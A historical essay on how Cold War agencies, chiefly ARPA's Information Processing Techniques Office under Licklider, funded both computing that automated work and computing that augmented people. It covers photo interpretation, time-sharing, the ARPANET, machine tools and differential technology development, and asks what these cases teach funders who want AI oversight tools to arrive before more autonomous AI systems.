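# Cold War funding of human augmentation and its lessons for steering AI development

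## Automation, augmentation and differential development

From the late 1950s the United States military funded computing research on machines that would do intellectual work on their own, such as finding targets in photographs, translating Russian and, later, driving a vehicle. It also funded research on machines that would help a person do intellectual work better, by fetching documents, drawing graphs or testing a hypothesis while the person thought about the result.

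Much of the money came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), which the Defense Department founded in 1958. ARPA's computing office, the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), opened in 1962 with the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider as its first director. Its official purpose was command and control, meaning how commanders gather information and give orders to their forces. In practice, its programme managers, who picked projects and people, had wide discretion. DARPA's history page *Information Processing Techniques Office* lists computer graphics, networking, artificial intelligence and time-sharing among the fields the office advanced. Time-sharing lets many people use one computer interactively at once. The original office closed in 1986, but DARPA gives the date as 2010 because it counts a later office of the same name.

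Some researchers and funders want tools for understanding and controlling AI to be developed before AI systems become much more autonomous. Cold War computing looks like a relevant case, in which public money funded efforts to help people as well as efforts to replace them. Whether it funded both depends partly on how helping and replacing are defined.

### Three questions to ask of a system

Automation means building a machine to do a task in place of a person, including any judgement the task requires. Augmentation means building a machine that extends what a person can do while leaving the goals and decisions to that person. The engineer Douglas Engelbart popularized the term "augmentation" with *Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), and he used it for computing tools for thought, not drugs or implants. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues,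 2025) traces the division to the 1950s. The Dartmouth workshop of 1956 aimed to describe intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it, while Licklider and Engelbart, following the cyberneticists, looked for intelligence in the pairing of person and machine.

Three questions usually show whether a system is meant to automate human work or augment it: who sets the goal, who makes the decisions on the way to it, and whether the system keeps working if the person leaves the room.

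*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) gave what became augmentation's standard answer to the first two. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. Licklider thought the routine part was large because he had recorded his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by searching, calculating and plotting. In one instance he spent several hours on calculations to make six experiments comparable, and then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate.

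The third question distinguishes a tool from a replacement, since a slide rule does nothing without a person and a thermostat keeps working. But used alone, it gives the wrong answer for some systems. Licklider described large information and control centres whose designers had tried to automate everything, fallen short, and kept human operators for whatever the machine could not manage. He called these systems "semi-automatic". Such a centre stops without its operators, just as a slide rule does, yet the operators direct nothing and are there, in his words, "more to help than to be helped". A system can therefore depend completely on a person without augmenting anybody, and only the question about decisions identifies such cases.

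Licklider expected augmentation to be temporary. He thought machines would probably outdo the brain at most of its functions eventually, and an Air Force study group had guessed that it would be 1980 before they could do much militarily significant thinking alone. Licklider estimated that this left perhaps five years to develop the human-computer partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

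### Reading aerial photographs, three ways

One military task, interpreting spy photographs, passed through all of these arrangements. *Undercover Algorithm* (O'Connor, 2022) describes its early history using declassified CIA files. In August 1960 the first successful CORONA spy satellite brought back pictures of more Soviet territory than all 28 earlier U-2 flights combined, though at much lower resolution. The CIA's photo-interpreters were already keeping up only by working overtime, which their director, Arthur Lundahl, put at about 200,000 hours in one building. Within two months Lundahl had asked for research on machines that could tell man-made features from natural ones and find particular shapes. In June 1963 John Cain, who ran research and development at what was by then the National Photographic Interpretation Center, sorted the ways machines could help analysts into two categories: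 handling and viewing the film, and scanning and evaluating the picture.

Cain's first category is augmentation. Machinery moves and enlarges the film, and an analyst looks at every frame and writes every finding.

At the other extreme, a machine turns pictures into a report without human help. DARPA backed an attempt at this, and *SCORPIUS* (Onishi, 1991) reports that the programme, which ran from 1985 to 1990, demonstrated the automated extraction of intelligence from aerial images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the successor to Cain's organisation, now issues such reports routinely. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* (June 2025), the NGA puts a standard border reading "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) around them so that commanders know no person has touched the contents.

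A design can also mix automation and augmentation, with a machine scanning every frame and an analyst studying only those it flags. In *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*, Murray (1961) envisaged a machine that would spare trained staff by searching large numbers of mostly uninteresting photographs for one kind of object. Murray used the Mark I Perceptron, an early neural network with a 20-by-20 grid of light sensors, which learned shapes from examples. It could not register shades of grey, so Murray used silhouettes traced from aerial photographs. After training on a ship, it responded to the ship in all 12 test positions against a plain background and in 20 of 24 against clutter. It also raised a false alarm on 3 of 24 pictures that held only clutter. When trained to find aircraft parked inside protective earthworks, it detected 11 of 12 and gave false alarms about 6 per cent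 of the time.

| | Augmented | Mixed | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Commander and analyst | Commander and analyst, partly by choosing which shapes to search for | Commander and designer, in advance |
| Who makes the decisions? | The analyst, on every frame | The machine on the frames it discards, the analyst on the rest | The machine, on every frame |
| What happens without the analyst? | Nothing | Flagged frames pile up unread | Reports keep coming |

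In the middle column, the machine can make most of the decisions even though a human makes every positive identification. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 frames of sea include a ship, and that the machine performs at Murray's rates for cluttered scenes, 83 per cent detection and 12 per cent false alarms. These rates rest on a couple of dozen presentations each, so they serve only as an illustration. The machine flags 83 frames with ships and about 1,190 empty ones. An analyst examines these 1,270 or so frames and makes the final decision on each. The machine discards the rest, including 17 with ships, and nobody looks at them.

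Cain knew what was at stake and still wanted the machine to take on part of the judgement. According to the 1963 plan, the centre was near the limit of what its staff could scan, and better film handling would not raise that limit much, because highly trained people would still spend their hours on pictures in which nothing had changed. This is a serious argument against pure augmentation wherever the volume of material grows faster than the number of people to examine it. But the centre tried from 1963 to 1966 to turn the perceptron into a usable tool and then dropped it. O'Connor quotes an official judgement from January 1966 that all the recognition systems developed so far had "serious deficiencies".

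### The same machine under either label

How an agency uses a ship detector determines which column of the table it belongs in. The agency can put the detector's output straight into a report, use it to decide which frames an analyst sees, or run it only after the analyst has finished, to check for anything missed. The hardware and the program are the same in each case, but decisions are divided differently between the analyst and the machine. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven, the agency's image-recognition programme, as part of analysts' workflows, but the agency also circulates products that no analyst has handled.

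A technology can also find uses far from its original purpose. Fortune (2026) reports that a team at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, took a neural network trained to find missile launchers in Russian forests and ran it on mammograms from a Boston hospital. A funder who had classified the network by its military purpose would have missed this medical use.

Augmentation also usually involves automation. In a paper on the design of a workstation for RADIUS, a research programme on image understanding, Newman (1993) proposed to help image analysts by automating selected parts of their work, first to remove tedium and then to speed up the rest. Similarly, a pocket calculator automates long division while augmenting the engineer who needs the result, so whether a project automates or augments depends on which task one considers. Historians who classify grants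 under one heading or the other have to make that choice each time, and a programme manager seeking money had some freedom to choose the description that funders preferred.

### Oversight is narrower than augmentation

An oversight-enhancing tool helps people understand, check, correct or stop an AI system, or reason better about decisions concerning one. Not all augmentation tools do this; a word processor, for example, augments its user but does not help oversee AI. The need for oversight-enhancing tools grows with autonomous systems, which pursue a goal through many steps without a person deciding each one. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, are the current example of such systems.

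The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, lists four places where monitoring can apply: the hardware a model runs on, the prompts people give it, its internal computations and its outputs. A display that lets an engineer trace why a model gave an answer would be both an oversight tool and an augmentation tool. A filter that blocks dangerous outputs before anyone sees them is also an oversight tool, since people use it to constrain the model, but it counts as automation under the three questions. Oversight tools can therefore be either augmentation or automation, and funding augmentation in general may produce very little oversight. Overseeing a system that produces more than people can read will probably involve some automation, for the reason Cain gave about film.

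### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that bans are weak because somebody will probably develop any feasible technology with large commercial potential. For some technologies, such as a destructive machine that copies itself in the wild, a single breach would defeat the ban. But societies have some power over how fast each technology develops, and possibly over the sequence, so Bostrom argued that they should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biology, that would mean developing vaccines, protective gear and sensors before biological weapons. He considered work that advances attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless trusted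 countries did it.

Bostrom's 2002 paper supports both human augmentation and advanced AI, without arguing that augmentation should come first. It finds a strong initial case for pursuing "intelligence augmentation" vigorously, because it can make people smarter individually and collectively. But Bostrom also wanted superintelligence, meaning machine intellect far beyond the human level, to be developed early. He reasoned that its dangers would have to be faced eventually, and that once built it could advise on policy and speed up defences against other threats. Bostrom's principle of differential development can be applied to put oversight tools ahead of more autonomous systems, but he did not apply it that way in the paper.

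Twenty years later Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, adapted the idea for research funders and regulators. Their model was clean energy, where governments had advanced one set of technologies to limit the harm from another. They proposed looking across a whole portfolio of technologies for ways in which one reduces the risk of another, and then acting on the relative timing. Besides risk-increasing technologies they distinguished three protective kinds, for which Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a separate chapter by one of the co-authors, supplies examples:

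- A safety technology modifies the risky one. From the 1960s, coded locks on American nuclear weapons reduced the chance of misuse.
- A defensive technology lowers the danger and leaves the risky technology as it is, as seat belts do for cars.
- A substitute delivers similar benefits with less risk, as solar power can in place of coal.

The locks are also a warning, because the armed forces resented them and were slow to fit them. Sandberg notes a report that the codes may have been set to all zeros.

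Under this scheme, a monitor built into an AI system is a safety technology. An augmentation tool could be a substitute for an autonomous agent if a person using it gets comparable work done. That condition is hard to meet. For example, better film handling was no substitute for automatic scanning once the satellites were sending back more film than people could look at.

Sandbrink and colleagues add that the approach is of practical use only if somebody can foresee what a technology will do and somebody can alter its timing. They found that both are sometimes possible. *Differential technology development* (2022) offered a "principle" of responsible innovation in its October 2022 version, but the December 2023 revision makes the more modest claim of offering "one lens" for generating options, which wider deliberation must then weigh. Foresight is the harder condition to meet for computing.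 Sandberg expects the approach to work best where a protective technology acts directly on the problem, and less well for general-purpose technologies, which have many mixed effects. Even specialists with every incentive to foresee how a technology will be used can fail. In the 1960s Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers used the book in designing the stealth bomber.

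The difficulty is acute in AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that software for finding security flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, so money meant for protection can speed up the threat. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds that safety may be harder to accelerate than capability because it is harder to measure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that capabilities, deployment and revenues are rising faster than the ability to measure and manage the risks. The order in which protective and dangerous technologies arrive therefore matters more, and there is less time to change it.

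ARPA's officials had no doctrine of differential development. Bostrom's paper appeared forty years after IPTO opened, and the people who chose between replacing analysts and equipping them had their own reasons. Who chose between automation and augmentation during the Cold War, on what grounds, and what did the funding produce that would not otherwise have existed? Do any lessons apply to a funder today who wants tools for overseeing AI to arrive before more autonomous systems?

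## How ARPA's computing office came to fund both aims, 1957–1969

ARPA's computing programme began with leftovers from an air defence system that its designers meant to be largely automatic. SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was a network of computer centres for detecting Soviet bombers and coordinating the defence against them. Before SAGE, operators passed reports by telephone and teletype and plotted them by hand. According to *The Organization of Federal Support* (National Research Council, 1999), part of a history of government computing research, each SAGE centre had two IBM computers, one running and one on standby. The computers took in data from more than 100 sources, mostly radars, and operators tracked and identified aircraft on cathode-ray screens. The first centre opened in 1958 and the last of the 23 in 1963, at a total cost of $8 billion to $12 billion. By then the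 military feared missiles more than bombers, and SAGE was already out of date.

In 1951 Licklider joined the MIT air defence study that preceded SAGE, as what he called its "token psychologist", and he later advised MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which developed the system. In November 1958 he reported to the Air Force for a committee on the roles of men in its future systems, and used SAGE as an example of what to avoid. He called it "too much a matter of men aiding the machine", and in 1960 he extended this complaint to "semi-automatic" centres in general. Commanders and weapons directors still made decisions, so his complaint concerned the many people around them who filled gaps in the program. He wanted machines to do more of the clerical work so that people could spend their time thinking.

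Licklider had sketched an alternative in an August 1957 manuscript, "The Truly SAGE System". He proposed keeping SAGE's large computers and the communication lines between its centres, but for scientists and engineers instead of air defence crews. Several people would use each computer at once, by typing, drawing or speaking. SAGE ran a single procedure for everybody, whereas each user of Licklider's centre would bring a different problem. IBM and American Airlines also used SAGE's technology in SABRE, a seat-reservation system of the early 1960s, but its users all followed the same fixed steps, and the machine decided which seat to reserve or cancel.

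### The case for an interim partnership

Licklider turned his complaint about SAGE into a research plan in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, which he wrote largely with Air Force funding. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it depend on each other to survive. He said that no such partnership between people and computers existed yet.

Licklider began with two limits of the computers of 1960. First, they could solve only problems that somebody had already formulated completely, because the programmer had to foresee every alternative. Much of the difficulty in research comes earlier, in finding the right question, and Licklider thought a machine could help by turning up flaws in the reasoning while a person tried one idea after another. Second, computers calculated quickly but were useless for urgent decisions. He imagined a commander in battle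 who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and waits until next week for the computer to spend 5 minutes assembling the program and 47 seconds finding the answer. The commander gets 20 feet of paper covered in numbers, which only suggest a tactic to simulate next, and by then the battle is over.

His evidence that machines could do much of the labour was a record of his own working hours. Clerical work had filled most of his "thinking" time, and he admitted that it had also determined, to "an embarrassingly great extent", which problems he tried. If he was typical, a machine that did the searching and plotting would change what scientists attempted as well as how fast they worked. But he offered no measurements from anybody using such a machine.

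Licklider divided the labour according to what people and computers each did well. Computers were fast and exact but could do only what their programs allowed for, so their routine work would include turning a rough hypothesis into a model, running the model against data and plotting the result. People were slow and imprecise but could change course when they learned something new, so they would take over when something improbable happened. Licklider warned that the combined probability of such events is "often much too large to neglect". He let the computer evaluate proposed courses of action by statistics or game theory where the data allowed it, and gave it a secondary role in diagnosis and pattern recognition. He qualified even the rule that people set the goals, expecting it to hold "at least in the early years".

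Licklider then listed what was missing. Computers were too fast and expensive to sit idle while one person thought, so many people would have to share each machine. Storing a scientific literature would take billions of bits and, at the prices of the time, billions of dollars, so he proposed leaving most of the text in books. Memory also had to be better organised, because people look for things by name or by resemblance. He recommended a branching store devised by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, in which each letter of a name leads to the next and the last leads to the entry. Most computers had nothing better than an electric typewriter for input and output, and Licklider wanted a surface on which person and machine could both draw. He thought military commanders might also need speech recognition, since they could not be taken away from work to learn typing, and he reported that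 several organisations would gladly try to build a 2,000-word recogniser in five years.

The remaining obstacle was language. Licklider observed that people give each other goals but have to give computers an exact course of action. He saw two ways to narrow the gap. Researchers could write programs that found their own procedures for reaching a stated goal, which was a central ambition of artificial intelligence. Or a person could call up ready-made routines by name and string them together like words in a sentence. He thought the second method was simpler and unduly neglected, but he counted both as routes to symbiosis. AI was therefore part of his plan for augmentation more than two years before he had any public money to distribute.

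His concession that machines would probably win in the end was partly tactical. He wrote that it was worthwhile to "avoid argument with (other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence", and the word "other" included him among them. He had been impressed by a program that proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students, with similar mistakes. Having conceded the distant future to machines, he only had to show that people and computers would work together for long enough beforehand to justify the investment. That argument could hold even if his forecast was far off. Ten years of use, rather than fifteen, could still justify five years of development if the partnership was as valuable as he believed. The argument would fail if machines overtook the partnership before it was built.

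### From the Air Force to ARPA

Licklider had to compete for money. In 1961 he drafted a report called "The Cerebral Frontier" for a panel of the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, on behalf of a committee on "Artificial Intelligences, Bionics, and Man–Computer Symbiosis". Bionics meant engineering modelled on living things. He presented symbiosis as the most practical of the three fields and admitted that they overlapped. He recommended that the Air Force fund AI too, because able young researchers were eager to do the work. He probably had in mind the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky, who had attended his seminar at Harvard, and John McCarthy, with whom he had worked on time-sharing. He therefore supported AI partly because he thought well of particular researchers.

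The study that led to IPTO recommended that the Defense Department ultimately aim for an automated command and control system. ARPA commissioned it from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research institute that advised the Pentagon, after the Kennedy administration called for improvements in command and control. The institute's team, which reported in November 1961, thought that people overrated what computers could do at the time, and that for the present commanders' staffs must remain "the dominant information processing elements of the system". They recommended research on communication between machines and users, which was close to Licklider's agenda, and on pattern perception, learning, problem solving and decision making, which was close to that of AI. They also wanted better programming techniques and more dependable machines. They did not mention time-sharing, which soon became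 IPTO's largest undertaking.

The Pentagon had a more immediate reason to give ARPA a computing programme. The Air Force no longer wanted the AN/FSQ-32, an expensive back-up computer for SAGE that one former ARPA staff member remembered as an embarrassing white elephant. The System Development Corporation (SDC), the non-profit contractor in Santa Monica that had written SAGE's software, was losing Air Force work. In June 1961 the Pentagon's research directorate assigned ARPA a programme called Command and Control Research. ARPA spent $5.8 million to install the computer at SDC and pay the company to study war games and command systems.

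ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, hired Licklider to run the programme, along with a small one in behavioural science, and Licklider arrived in October 1962. Ruina spent most of his time on missile defence, and Licklider found him relieved to have somebody in charge of the office. Licklider believed that command and control was impossible without interactive computing, and he ran the programme accordingly. He later said, "It really wasn't a command and control research program." Ruina had come to a similar view after intelligence officials described to him what they would do with large computers. He found their ideas absurd and concluded that the hardware existed but people did not know how to use it.

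By early 1964 the programme had taken the name Information Processing Techniques. SDC's funding had fallen from about $6 million to about $2 million by the time Licklider left in 1964. The whole programme, however, grew from $9 million in the 1963 fiscal year to $14 million in 1965, with more and more of the money going to universities. The programme was still only about a twentieth of ARPA's budget.

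ARPA did not have this much freedom in every field. In 1962 the House Appropriations Committee cut ARPA's $2 million programme of research on weather control because other federal agencies were already studying the weather, and ARPA closed it within a year. In computing, no military service had a strong prior claim, and the initial $6 million was large enough for Licklider to start new projects by redirecting existing funds. These bureaucratic conditions did as much as his writing on symbiosis to give him the chance to set a direction.

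### Nine contractors and one large project

In April 1963 Licklider sent a memorandum to the nine organisations he was funding, addressing them as "Members and Affiliates of the Intergalactic Computer Network". They were SDC, the Stanford Research Institute, Stanford University, the University of California's campuses at Berkeley and Los Angeles, the Carnegie Institute of Technology, MIT, and the companies Information International and Thompson-Ramo-Wooldridge. Eight of them did work related to time-sharing. Four of those eight also had budgets for AI: Allen Newell's group at Carnegie, McCarthy's at Stanford, Minsky's at MIT, and SDC, which worked on heuristic programming (programs that use fallible rules of thumb).

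MIT received the largest of these university contracts. Its Project MAC, whose name stood variously for Man and Computer, Machine-Aided Cognition and Multi-Access Computer, received $25 million from 1963 to 1970, according to the National Research Council. The project brought together Minsky's AI research, a time-sharing system, computer-aided design and the study of computer languages and devices. The council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999) reports that roughly a third of an annual budget of $2.3 million (about $770,000) went to AI, with few specific objectives. The council also reports there that MIT's AI laboratory received $1 million through the project, but doesn't give the period, so AI's share over the project's whole life is uncertain.

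Even the lower figure was enormous for the field. The Rockefeller Foundation had paid for the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 with a grant of $7,500, about a hundredth of what MAC spent on AI in a year. When McCarthy and Minsky started MIT's Artificial Intelligence Project in 1957, they asked the head of a military-funded laboratory for a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. The Air Force and the Office of Naval Research had funded Newell's early work at Carnegie modestly. The National Research Council judged that IPTO turned these small projects into a large field. After McCarthy moved to Stanford, IPTO built up a third AI centre there, and in 1965 it gave Stanford enough money to launch five team projects. Newell wrote in 1984 that nothing like this support "had been in our wildest imaginings".

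The human side of the partnership between people and computers received less attention. Licklider's behavioural science programme had about $2 million a year and paid for research on computer-aided teaching, modelling thought processes and human performance. Most grants in this part of the budget stayed at $100,000 to $200,000. He supported groups of psychologists at Michigan and Ohio State, hoping they would grow into large centres as the computing groups had. They did not, and he concluded that most social scientists wanted either to work alone or to run their own group. The limited research on people was a serious gap for augmentation, because the theory depended on what people could do with computers.

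### How IPTO chose its projects

Licklider found his contractors by asking many people which computer groups were best, a method he called amateur sociometry. He also brought about twenty researchers at a time to SDC to talk, partly to see "who was alive and who was interested in doing what". He then aimed for three or four large contracts and a number of small ones.

His successors followed this pattern. Unlike the National Science Foundation, IPTO did not send proposals to outside reviewers. A programme manager usually needed the agreement of only two people, the head of IPTO and the director of ARPA. The office did not have to spread its money across the country. It concentrated on a few universities and gave them contracts lasting several years, so doctoral students could count on support until they finished. Robert Taylor, who ran the office from 1966, told interviewers that he could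 not remember IPTO ever funding an individual's work. According to a history by the National Research Council, he reasoned that individual researchers could find money in many other places and large teams could not. A drawback of this concentration, according to the same history, was that ARPA did little to help the young researchers it had trained continue the same work at other universities.

ARPA could approve projects very quickly. In October 1965 Daniel Slotnick of the University of Illinois sent it an unsolicited proposal for a computer, the ILLIAC IV, that would work on many parts of a calculation at once. ARPA had a programme plan eight days later and signed the order to begin a week after that. The machine's estimated cost soon reached $21 million. Many experts doubted that it would work reliably or that enough problems would suit it, and outside reviewers might well have stopped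 the proposal or delayed it for months.

The historian Arthur Norberg attributes IPTO's success mainly to the quality of the researchers it recruited as managers and the freedom it gave them. Norberg (1997), in *DARPA's IPTO had Formidable Reputation*, adds that its programmes had specific objectives and were not general support for computing. This is hard to reconcile with the National Research Council's account of AI funding, in which researchers such as McCarthy, Minsky and Newell could treat their work in the first ten to fifteen years as essentially unfettered by immediate applications. The two descriptions probably apply to different contracts. MIT had to produce a working time-sharing system, while the AI researchers next door had few definite results to deliver.

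Each director could also pick the next one. Licklider chose Ivan Sutherland, a young researcher from MIT and Lincoln Laboratory, in 1964. Taylor, by his own account a convert to Licklider's view of interactive computing, followed from NASA in 1966, and Lawrence Roberts of Lincoln Laboratory succeeded him. In *An Interview with Lawrence G. Roberts* (Norberg, 1989), Roberts recalled turning the job down several times because he was enjoying his research. Then Charles Herzfeld, the director of ARPA, called the head of Lincoln Laboratory, which received about 51 per cent of its funding from the agency. The laboratory head told Roberts that the move would be good for his career, and Roberts went, knowing from the first day that he would take over the office.

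Roberts had dealt with the office as a researcher before he joined it. He and Sutherland had worked together at Lincoln Laboratory, and when Sutherland became director, he went back to ask whether Roberts needed funding. An office like this can recognise good work quickly and pursue one idea for a decade. It also leaves the balance between automation and augmentation to a handful of colleagues, and no outside reviewer had a regular occasion to question their judgement.

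### Did IPTO choose augmentation over AI?

IPTO funded both computing to help people think and research on thinking machines, because Licklider did not regard the two aims as alternatives. His writings emphasise the first aim, and he opposed the early automation of command and turned a programme of command studies into one of interactive computing. But the same office became the country's main supporter of AI research, and Norberg writes that the field "virtually owes its progress to IPTO support and leadership". Licklider spent most on time-sharing, which served both aims.

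Before time-sharing, most people used a large computer by handing in a job and waiting for the result, a method called batch processing. A time-sharing system switches the processor from one user to the next so quickly that each person seems to have the whole machine. The case for it was partly arithmetical. The National Research Council cites a rule of thumb known as Grosch's law, by which the power *P* of a large computer rose with the square of its cost *C*:

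*P = kC²*, where *k* is a constant.

Under Grosch's law, a computer that costs *C* has power *kC²*. If ten groups that can each afford such a computer pool their money, they can buy one machine for 10*C* with power 100*kC²*. Each group's share is then 10*kC²*, ten times the power it could have bought alone, minus whatever the machine loses in switching between users. A group gets more when the others are idle. The advantage depended on Grosch's law, however, and small computers were already challenging the shared ones by the late 1960s.

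The cost argument for sharing computers was weakest for the military, which was paying. In 1962 Licklider and a co-author wrote that cost mattered less in critical military systems, and that it was "no longer wholly uneconomic" for one person to think with a medium-sized computer. Licklider's main reason for sharing was that he wanted what he had called a "thinking center", where people would share information and programs as well as a processor, and he wanted to connect such centres into a network.

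AI researchers helped invent time-sharing. McCarthy proposed it at MIT in a 1959 memorandum. Soon afterwards he, Licklider and Fredkin began work on a small experimental system at Bolt, Beranek and Newman, the consulting firm where Licklider then worked. The system served two people on teletypewriters at first, and later five. Under Project MAC, AI researchers benefited from the results. MIT's Compatible Time-Sharing System, which the National Science Foundation had originally funded, had 24 terminals across the campus in 1964 and eventually 160, of which 30 could run at once. People could write and correct their programs while connected to the system, which was as useful for testing AI programs as for engineering work such as plotting curves.

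AI research also produced tools for other programmers. McCarthy designed the language LISP for handling symbols and logic, and it needed a way to free memory automatically when a program had finished with it. The National Research Council traces LISP's influence through later general-purpose languages as far as Java. Licklider also expected AI to help computer users more directly, because a computer that could recognise speech or handwriting would be easier to work with. His AI budget covered drawing tablets and other means of communication between people and machines, along with theorem-proving and problem-solving. Much of this work could be classed as either AI or human augmentation.

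Time-sharing suited augmentation less well than Licklider's plans suggest. Wesley Clark, who had designed Lincoln Laboratory's TX-2 computer, argued at MIT in 1960 that time-sharing had a serious limitation. Driving a graphic display took so much of a computer's time that early shared systems could not support it, and most of their users had only a typewriter. Clark thought that people should have direct use of a machine with a screen. Licklider admired the TX-2, but whenever he had to choose he favoured time-sharing, in effect putting limited interaction for many people ahead of a richer form for a few. He did so even when it meant making Engelbart's laboratory use a distant shared computer, against its own proposal.

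Licklider was also careful about what he promised for AI. The National Research Council cites a 1964 paper in which he called AI central to ARPA's mission because advanced command and control would depend on it. In the paper, he wrote that AI researchers were working on problems that "happen to be relevant and basic" and that their tools promised to be useful for military information processing, but he gave no date by which machines would take over any part of command.

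IPTO therefore clearly chose interactive computing over both batch processing and the war-game studies it had inherited. The evidence does not show that it preferred augmentation to AI. Its budget grew by more than half in two years, so Licklider could fund both groups. Because he did not have to cut either one, his priorities are much harder to infer.

### Sketchpad, Sutherland and the origin of the ARPANET

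Sutherland had built one of the clearest examples of augmentation before he came to ARPA. In Sketchpad, his 1963 MIT thesis project, a person drew on the screen of the TX-2 with a light pen and the computer handled the drawing as data. Licklider thought highly of it and so wanted Sutherland to succeed him. As director from 1964 to 1966, Sutherland made computer graphics one of IPTO's main subjects and funded Roberts to combine displays with time-sharing, which partly met Clark's objection.

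Yet Sutherland had less faith in the partnership than Licklider had. People were then discussing a semi-automated laboratory in which a mathematician could prove theorems with a computer's help. Sutherland said the laboratory would be "useless" if AI researchers built a machine that proved new theorems by itself. He predicted that in the distant future interest would move to computers that sensed and acted on the world directly. Like Licklider, he expected machines to surpass people eventually but still funded tools that people could use in the meantime, and he spent heavily on graphics.

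Taylor continued to fund both aims. In 1966, the year he took over, the Stanford Research Institute opened an AI centre with IPTO support. The centre's goal was to develop "automatons capable of gathering, processing, and transmitting information in a hostile environment", and it soon began work on a robot called Shakey. Engelbart's laboratory was at the same institute, so IPTO was funding work there both on machines that could act without people and on machines that could help people think.

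Taylor had also noticed that people who shared a computer became a community, since they could communicate through it and use each other's programs, which users of different computers could not do. Roberts had reached a similar conclusion from his own research. In 1962 he spent evenings at an Air Force conference in Virginia talking with Licklider and other builders of time-sharing systems, and came away convinced that the next problem was to connect those systems. He told Norberg that everything he had written for the TX-2 was useless to the rest of the world because there was only one TX-2. He and Thomas Marill then showed that distant computers could work together, but the telephone system was too slow and unreliable for practical use.

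Taylor started the network project that became the ARPANET and brought Roberts to Washington to run it. According to Norberg, its official purpose was to let researchers share computers, programs and results so that IPTO would not pay for the same work twice. Licklider had imagined a few large centres serving many users, but Roberts designed a distributed network. It could carry both AI researchers' programs and engineers' drawings and, like time-sharing, did not commit the office to either aim.

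IPTO did not have to name a particular military use for such work. ARPA noted in its programme description for fiscal year 1966 that the Defense Department used more than two-thirds of the federal government's computing resources and would benefit when manufacturers sold better machines. Roberts, who was about to take charge of the office, had seen some of the military's own systems, but he told Norberg that "they looked so primitive to me that I did not pay much attention".

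## Machine tools and machine translation: two explicit choices outside ARPA, 1949–1966

IPTO could afford to fund both automation and augmentation, but the choice between them was clearer in two other fields. The Air Force spent heavily on a method of automating machine tools that moved decisions out of the workshop, although rival methods left more of them to the machinist. In translation, three government agencies had paid for a decade of research on replacing translators when they asked outside advisers what to fund next. The advisers compared that research with machines that helped translators.

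### Recording a machinist or writing a program

A machine tool, such as a lathe or milling machine, shapes metal by moving a cutter and a workpiece against each other. A machinist working by hand chooses how fast the machine turns and how fast the cutter advances, and adjusts both by the look and sound of the cut. Factories in the 1940s could automate this work with cams or templates, but needed new ones for each new part. Engineers wanted a machine that could switch to another part when someone changed the tape.

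At General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York, Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee made the tape by recording a person at work. Noble's history *Forces of Production* (2011, first published in 1984) describes their system, called record-playback, which they demonstrated in 1947. An operator cut a part in the ordinary way or guided a stylus around a template. Generators turned the movement along each axis into an electrical signal, and a recorder stored the signals side by side on magnetic tape. On playback, the signals controlled motors that repeated the movements to within a thousandth of an inch. The recording included small corrections that machinists make without thinking, such as allowing for a worn tool. Holmes and Peaslee also meant users to erase mistakes and cut out the pauses in which a machinist measured the part.

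Numerical control started from a drawing instead. A programmer listed the coordinates of the cutter's path and punched them into a tape, and the control system turned the numbers into movements. Its leading promoter was John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, who needed accurate templates for checking the blades' curves. His toolroom calculated 17 points along a two-foot curve, joined them by hand and filed the metal to shape, sometimes with errors of two hundredths of an inch. Parsons proposed using IBM accounting machines to calculate 200 points, so close together that nobody would have to draw the curve. He sold the idea to the Air Force, and MIT's Servomechanisms Laboratory developed it with Air Force funding. The laboratory demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine in September 1952. By then Parsons had lost his place in the project.

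Record-playback only partly augmented machinists. A machinist made every decision about the cut once, and the machine then repeated the cut from tape for as long as the factory wanted the part. Harry Palmer, Holmes's superior at GE, called the system a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", and its designers expected factories to hire cheaper operators for the rest of the work.

F. P. Caruthers, an engineer on Long Island, designed something closer to augmentation. He had already built tape-controlled lathes but came to think that programming them away from the machine wasted their operators' skill. His Specialmatic, which he began designing in 1956, came with punched steel keys that stood for the machine's operations. The operator put the keys into a rotating drum in the order the part required, set the speeds with dials, and could change either after cutting a trial piece. To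 repeat the job later, the operator needed only a note of the keys and settings.

### The Air Force creates a market

MIT's demonstration persuaded few private buyers. Toolmakers thought the return uncertain, had little experience with electronics, and feared that early models would soon be obsolete. When MIT's project ended in June 1955, the aircraft industry had only a few limited programmes under way.

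That summer William Webster of the Air Materiel Command and his colleagues found another source of money. The Air Force planned to spend $60 million in the 1956 fiscal year stockpiling large machine tools for a future war. Many were to have tracer control, in which a stylus follows a template. Webster's group had the specifications changed to numerical control and arranged for contractors to use the machines instead of storing them.

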